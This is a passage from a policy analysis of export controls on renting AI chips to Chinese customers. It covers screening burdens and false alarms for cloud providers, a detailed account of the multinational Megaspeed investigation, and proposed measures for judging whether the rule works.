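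Nearly every government treats money laundering as a crime, but renting chips to a Chinese company is legal in most countries, and several governments want the business. A Malaysian agency will therefore be slower to share the name of a Chinese chatbot developer than the name of a suspected drug trafficker, however the reporting form is designed.

Companies that rent hundreds of AI chips at a time should be easier to monitor than bank customers, because there are far fewer of them. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on financial crime compliance in 2022, because they have to monitor enormous numbers of accounts. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal gave up much of this advantage by covering almost all infrastructure services. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues,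 noted that it would have included domain name resolution and proxy services, neither of which helps anyone train a model. The think tank ITIF shared the aim of stopping foreign hackers, but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective.

### Small providers and wrongful refusals

The $100,000 ownership check would take 5.5% of a provider's yearly revenue from a customer renting 76 chips, the suggested reporting floor, but it would hardly matter on a rental of 1,000. Governments could ask for an identifier and the parent company's name at the floor, and keep the full investigation for customers near the limit. The 2024 proposal also described a consortium that would give smaller providers tools and expertise for detecting abuse, which would suit a data centre in Johor with two compliance staff.

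Official estimates can understate this work. BIS expected the January 2026 rule to bring 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. That might be enough time to fill in the form, but not to ask a Chinese cloud company for a list of its remote users and check that the list is accurate.

Screening also produces false alarms, especially among small customers. Suppose a provider has 5,000 customers, of whom 50 are covered companies, and its software flags 90% of the covered companies and 3% of the rest. It flags 45 covered companies and about 149 other customers, so about three in four alarms are wrong. Different Chinese names often have the same spelling in Latin letters, which makes mistakes more likely for the people the software examines most closely.

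A provider with 194 alarms and no spare staff to review them may refuse every flagged customer. Banks have similarly closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms when checking them would have cost more than the accounts earned. The law could discourage this by protecting providers that made a reasonable, documented check but turned out to be wrong. Providers should tell refused customers which fact caused the refusal, unless that would expose an investigation. Customers should also be able to send evidence to a regulator that replies within days, because a Singaporean start-up waiting for chips may not survive a three-month review.

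## Enforcing the rules and judging whether they work

Since 2024, three governments have investigated Megaspeed International, the Singapore-based company that became South-east Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. By 1 December 2026 prosecutors had announced no charges against the company, although BIS had put it on the Entity List the week before. The case is the best available evidence of how enforcement works when the chips, the company and the supplier's records are in different countries.

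### Megaspeed from 2023 to 2026

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. It took its current name in March 2023 and became an official Nvidia cloud partner that November, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). Late that year Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who ran the company, transferred her ownership to a new Singaporean firm, Swiftdata. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025.

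Much of the business ran through Speedmatrix, a Malaysian affiliate that installed its own servers in data centres where it was a tenant. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, was one large customer. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing in South-east Asia, and took some of their assets as collateral.

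The fullest official account of the investigations is *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. Information about the US side comes mainly from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, which ABC News reported. AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026) gives the date of the Malaysian police inquiry.

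| Date | United States | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry into possible export violations | | |
| February 2025 | | Police and customs start investigating possible false declarations | |
| April 2025 | | | Police open an inquiry into alleged transit of diverted chips |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed | | |
| June 2025 | BIS checks Megaspeed in Singapore; Nvidia stops selling to it | Police interview Huang and impound her passport | |
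| July 2025 | | Police ask US authorities for help with an American supplier | Permit rule for exports and transit of AI chips begins |
| Later in 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead | Police repeat their request | |
| February 2026 | | Police return Huang's passport and bar her from re-entering | |
| November 2026 | BIS lists Megaspeed and six related companies | Investigation into Megaspeed continues | Trade ministry denies having cleared Megaspeed |

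### Lawful renting and suspected diversion

Renting chips to Chinese customers was generally lawful before the November rule, so having such customers did not make Megaspeed a smuggler. Reuters' source said that prepayments like Apex's are common between data centre firms and their customers.

If Megaspeed had failed to deliver and Apex had seized the pledged servers, a company with a Chinese parent would have owned them. That change of ownership would probably have needed a licence, even if the servers had not moved.

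In the alleged diversion, companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore's police are investigating whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to the declarations. Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, relays a report by The Information that Megaspeed and Speedmatrix shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China over two years. That is more than Bloomberg's figure for everything Megaspeed imported. Both figures are minimums, so they can both be right, but subtracting one from the other would not show how many chips are still in Malaysia. Megaspeed says its business was lawful, and China has denied the allegation.

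Who controlled Megaspeed also matters, because the headquarters test already applied to chip shipments. If Megaspeed's real headquarters was in mainland China or Hong Kong, some sales to it may have been unlawful even if every server stayed in Johor. Singapore's company records list a Singaporean as sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. Reporters who visited Swiftdata's registered address found an interior design firm, which is a good reason to investigate but proves nothing about ownership.

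In February 2026, Singapore's police decided they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to downplay her role, and issued a stern warning, which is not a conviction. They have not reached conclusions about the company. They had not investigated Huang for espionage. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Reports of her relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, brought the case to wide public attention in November.

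The American listing did not require a conviction. *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives the standard as "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts. BIS said it listed the seven companies because of a significant risk that they were or would become involved in diversion. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, called its listing erroneous, and promised to challenge it.

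### Where the time went

Each authority had evidence that another one needed.

| Authority | Evidence it could get | Law it could apply | What it needed from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS and the Justice Department | American suppliers' sales records | US export and criminal law | Access to premises and people in Singapore and Malaysia |
| Singapore's police and customs | Declarations made in Singapore; company officers while they were there | Fraud and false-declaration offences | American suppliers' records; proof of where the servers went |
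| Malaysia's trade ministry, customs and police | Servers in local data centres; goods at ports and airports | Permit rule since July 2025; false statements to customs | Purchase records; proof of arrival elsewhere |

Singapore's police began their investigation without knowing that the Commerce Department had opened one the year before. They learned of the American interest on 24 June 2025, when BIS came to check the company. The two governments had therefore investigated the same firm separately for about four months.

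The police then wanted information from Supermicro, an American server supplier. They say the company gave limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 have produced little. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, declined to speculate why, but said law enforcement agencies may have grounds for withholding information (AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026)). American prosecutors may well have wanted to protect their own case. Singapore had to decide what to do about Huang without evidence it considered relevant, and she left the country on the day she got her passport back.

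Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS agents in August 2025, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given permission to contact them. The agents refused to meet, and Kessler told them to follow procedure strictly. Some officials feared that the contact could taint the case. The Justice Department later took over the Megaspeed inquiry and asked Commerce to pause its work. The email may not have caused the transfer, since prosecutors often take over when an inquiry becomes criminal.

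BIS could have listed Megaspeed without waiting for a prosecution, because the standard for listing is much lower. It acted 17 months after its own check in Singapore. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that Treasury, State, the War Department and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing the company for months, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

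Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, explain that Commerce leads the committee that decides on listings. State, Defense and Energy are also members, and Treasury takes part where appropriate. Unnamed sources told them that Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House over the delay. The Commerce Department said no such conversation took place. President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

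The delay went beyond one company. When Curi and Caputo wrote on 11 November, Commerce had added no companies to the Entity List in more than a year. Rogelberg reports that it had also declined to list about 100 companies, including DeepSeek. There was a case for caution, because a listing can warn suspects and China can retaliate. But the lack of new listings was misleading for partner governments. A Malaysian landlord who checked the list before renting space to Speedmatrix in early 2026 would not have found the company on it.

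Singapore and the United States are working on a mechanism for sharing information and letting America "do its own enforcement", as Prime Minister Lawrence Wong put it in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026). Judging by the Megaspeed case, the mechanism should require each government to tell the other when it opens an inquiry into a company in the other's territory, unless that would endanger the inquiry. It should also set a deadline for answering requests for suppliers' records, even if the answer is a refusal. Malaysia should be included, since many of the servers went there.

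### What the enforcement tools can reach

An on-site check shows what is in a building on one day. An inspector can compare serial numbers with sales records but will not learn who logged in last month. BIS's June 2025 visit to Megaspeed was a voluntary post-shipment check, with Huang present. Malaysia's trade ministry also visited data centres that Speedmatrix used, but warned that such visits do not mean it has cleared a company (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips, and that count will be much more persuasive if officials can repeat it.

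A company can refuse a voluntary check, but refusing can contribute to its being put on the Entity List. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Add 26 to Entity List for Breaching Export Controls* (2024) reported that BIS listed companies partly for failing to comply with checks.

Partner governments can use laws against false declarations to act without enforcing American controls. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but lying to a supplier about who will use its servers can be fraud under Singaporean law. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences that included fraud in buying servers, which carry up to 20 years in prison. The same law might help with rentals. If a chip supplier asks a data centre in writing whether it will serve covered customers above the limit, a false answer could be an offence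 in Singapore as well as in the United States, but there may be no false statement to prosecute if the supplier never asks.

Putting a company on the Entity List cuts off its supplies, because BIS will probably refuse the licences its American suppliers need. Liang notes that spare parts also become harder to get. But BIS does not seize servers, so Speedmatrix can keep running the ones it has. Listing Apex also may not stop another provider from renting it a small number of chips, because BIS has never treated the rental itself as an export. For rentals above 12 million TPP, Apex was already a covered customer because of its Chinese parent.

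A supplier can act much faster than a government. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before BIS listed the company. That decision bound only Nvidia, so a server maker or reseller with Nvidia chips in stock could still have sold to Megaspeed. A BIS listing applies to every supplier under American jurisdiction, and the listed company can petition BIS to be removed. A customer that a supplier wrongly refuses may have no comparable way to appeal.

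The broadest threat is against countries that "tolerate evasion". Singapore is hard to classify because it refuses to enforce the American rule, but it has prosecuted server fraud and asked for evidence that Washington mostly did not provide. A fair test of tolerance would depend mainly on how quickly a government answers requests, whether it lets inspectors in and whether it prosecutes offences under its own law, and less on whether it has copied an American regulation.

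### Can BIS handle the work?

In the 2024 fiscal year, BIS had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 staff to cover every kind of export it controls. There is no current official figure for how many of its staff work on AI chips or how many cases each of them handles.

If BIS checked each of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects twice a year, and two agents spent a week on every check, the visits would take 468 weeks of work, enough to occupy about ten agents full time in one country. That estimate excludes reviewing licence applications and following up discrepancies. BIS could skip sites without AI chips and choose among the rest by risk, but partner governments' inspectors would still have to do much of the work.

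### Five ways to measure the system

To judge whether the rule works, an outsider would need figures from before and after it took effect on 19 November 2026. Providers and BIS hold most of the useful figures.

| Measure | Available in December 2026? | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing rented by covered customers, by country | Private estimates only | Falls if customers hide behind resellers or front companies |
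| Licence decisions and waiting times | BIS has them, but US law keeps individual applications confidential | Averages leave out applications still waiting |
| Contracts that move to countries without matching rules | Scattered news reports and company filings | The customer might have moved anyway |
| Detected diversion | Indictments, seizures and listings | More cases may mean more smuggling or better policing |
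| Effects on uninvolved customers | Complaints and anecdotes | Companies that gave up before applying leave no record |

Rented capacity is the most direct measure but among the hardest to get. The four reported rental contracts compared earlier total about 55,300 chips. Rogelberg cites a New York Times report of another, a $7 billion deal in which Oracle would lease chips to Tencent, with 100,000 chips awaiting shipment. A single leak can therefore almost triple the publicly known total even if the amount rented has not changed. If providers had to report their rentals, governments could publish quarterly totals by country without naming customers.

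The average time to decide a licence application can hide a backlog. Suppose BIS receives 100 applications, decides 40 in 30 days each, and still has 60 pending after three months. The average for completed cases is still 30 days. BIS should therefore publish how many applications are pending and for how long, as well as approvals and refusals. A low number of applications would also be ambiguous, because customers may have stopped renting, split their contracts to stay under the limit, or ignored the rule.

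To measure whether a rule moves rentals to countries without matching rules, an analyst could compare covered customers with other customers. If covered customers' rentals in such a country grow by 40% in a year and other customers' grow by 35%, the rule probably didn't cause most of the growth. The analyst also has to record where the chips are, because a count based on billing addresses could put a rental in the wrong country. ByteDance's rental in Norway, for example, involved a Singaporean subsidiary and a British provider.

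Diversion cases are easier to find. In June 2026, Malaysian customs seized 72 servers worth nearly RM53 million that had passed through Kuala Lumpur's airport without permits, according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026). If each server held eight chips, the seizure covered 576 chips, or about 0.1% of the 452,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China has obtained by smuggling. One seizure is weak evidence of control, but it doesn't show that 99.9% of smuggled chips get through, because the estimate covers several years and many routes.

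Cases also lag behind the exports they concern. The US Department of Justice charged a group in Florida over alleged exports from September 2023 to November 2025. A rise in indictments in 2027 may therefore reflect smuggling in 2025 more than the effect of the new rule. Analysts should date each case by when the chips moved and separate allegations from convictions.

To measure how the rules affect customers they don't target, it would be most useful to compare how long a Singaporean provider with no covered customers and an American competitor in the same city wait for new chips. BIS could use its own files to calculate the part of each wait caused by licensing. Regulators could also send providers test orders that differ only in the directors' names, to find out whether providers refuse lawful customers with Chinese names more often.

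### Why Chinese models are a poor test

The performance of a new Chinese model can't show whether the rule has worked, because rented American chips are only one of the things that go into a model. ChinaTalk estimates that these chips make up about 36% of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Chinese-made chips supply almost as much, and that supply may grow as Tencent and others shift their spending to them.

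Better training methods can also hide the effect of a control. If a developer loses half its computing power in a year when better methods double what each chip can achieve, its next model can use as much effective computation as its last. An observer would see no harm, even though the developer would have had twice as much effective computation without the control. Measuring the control's effect requires a comparison with what the developer would otherwise have built, which nobody can observe directly.

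Developers can also send a leading model many questions and train their own model on its answers, which reproduces some of its abilities with much less computing than it took to create them. If a Chinese company improved its model this way, the failure would be in controlling access to model interfaces, which the November rule does not clearly cover, and the limits on chips could still be working as intended.

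Timing also makes it harder to judge whether the rules work. Existing rentals can continue without a licence until 17 February 2027, and a developer may release a model months after finishing its training. Chinese models released in the first half of 2027 will therefore often have been trained under the old rules.

Model progress is more useful for judging the controls when developers disclose how they trained their models. DeepSeek published the chip type and chip-hours for its V3 model, and similar figures for later models would show whether a company was using fewer chips, different chips or better methods. Release dates offer another check, since Moonshot AI has warned that losing foreign computing could slow its major releases. If it loses that access and still releases on schedule, investigators would want to know whether the warning was exaggerated or the company found computing elsewhere.
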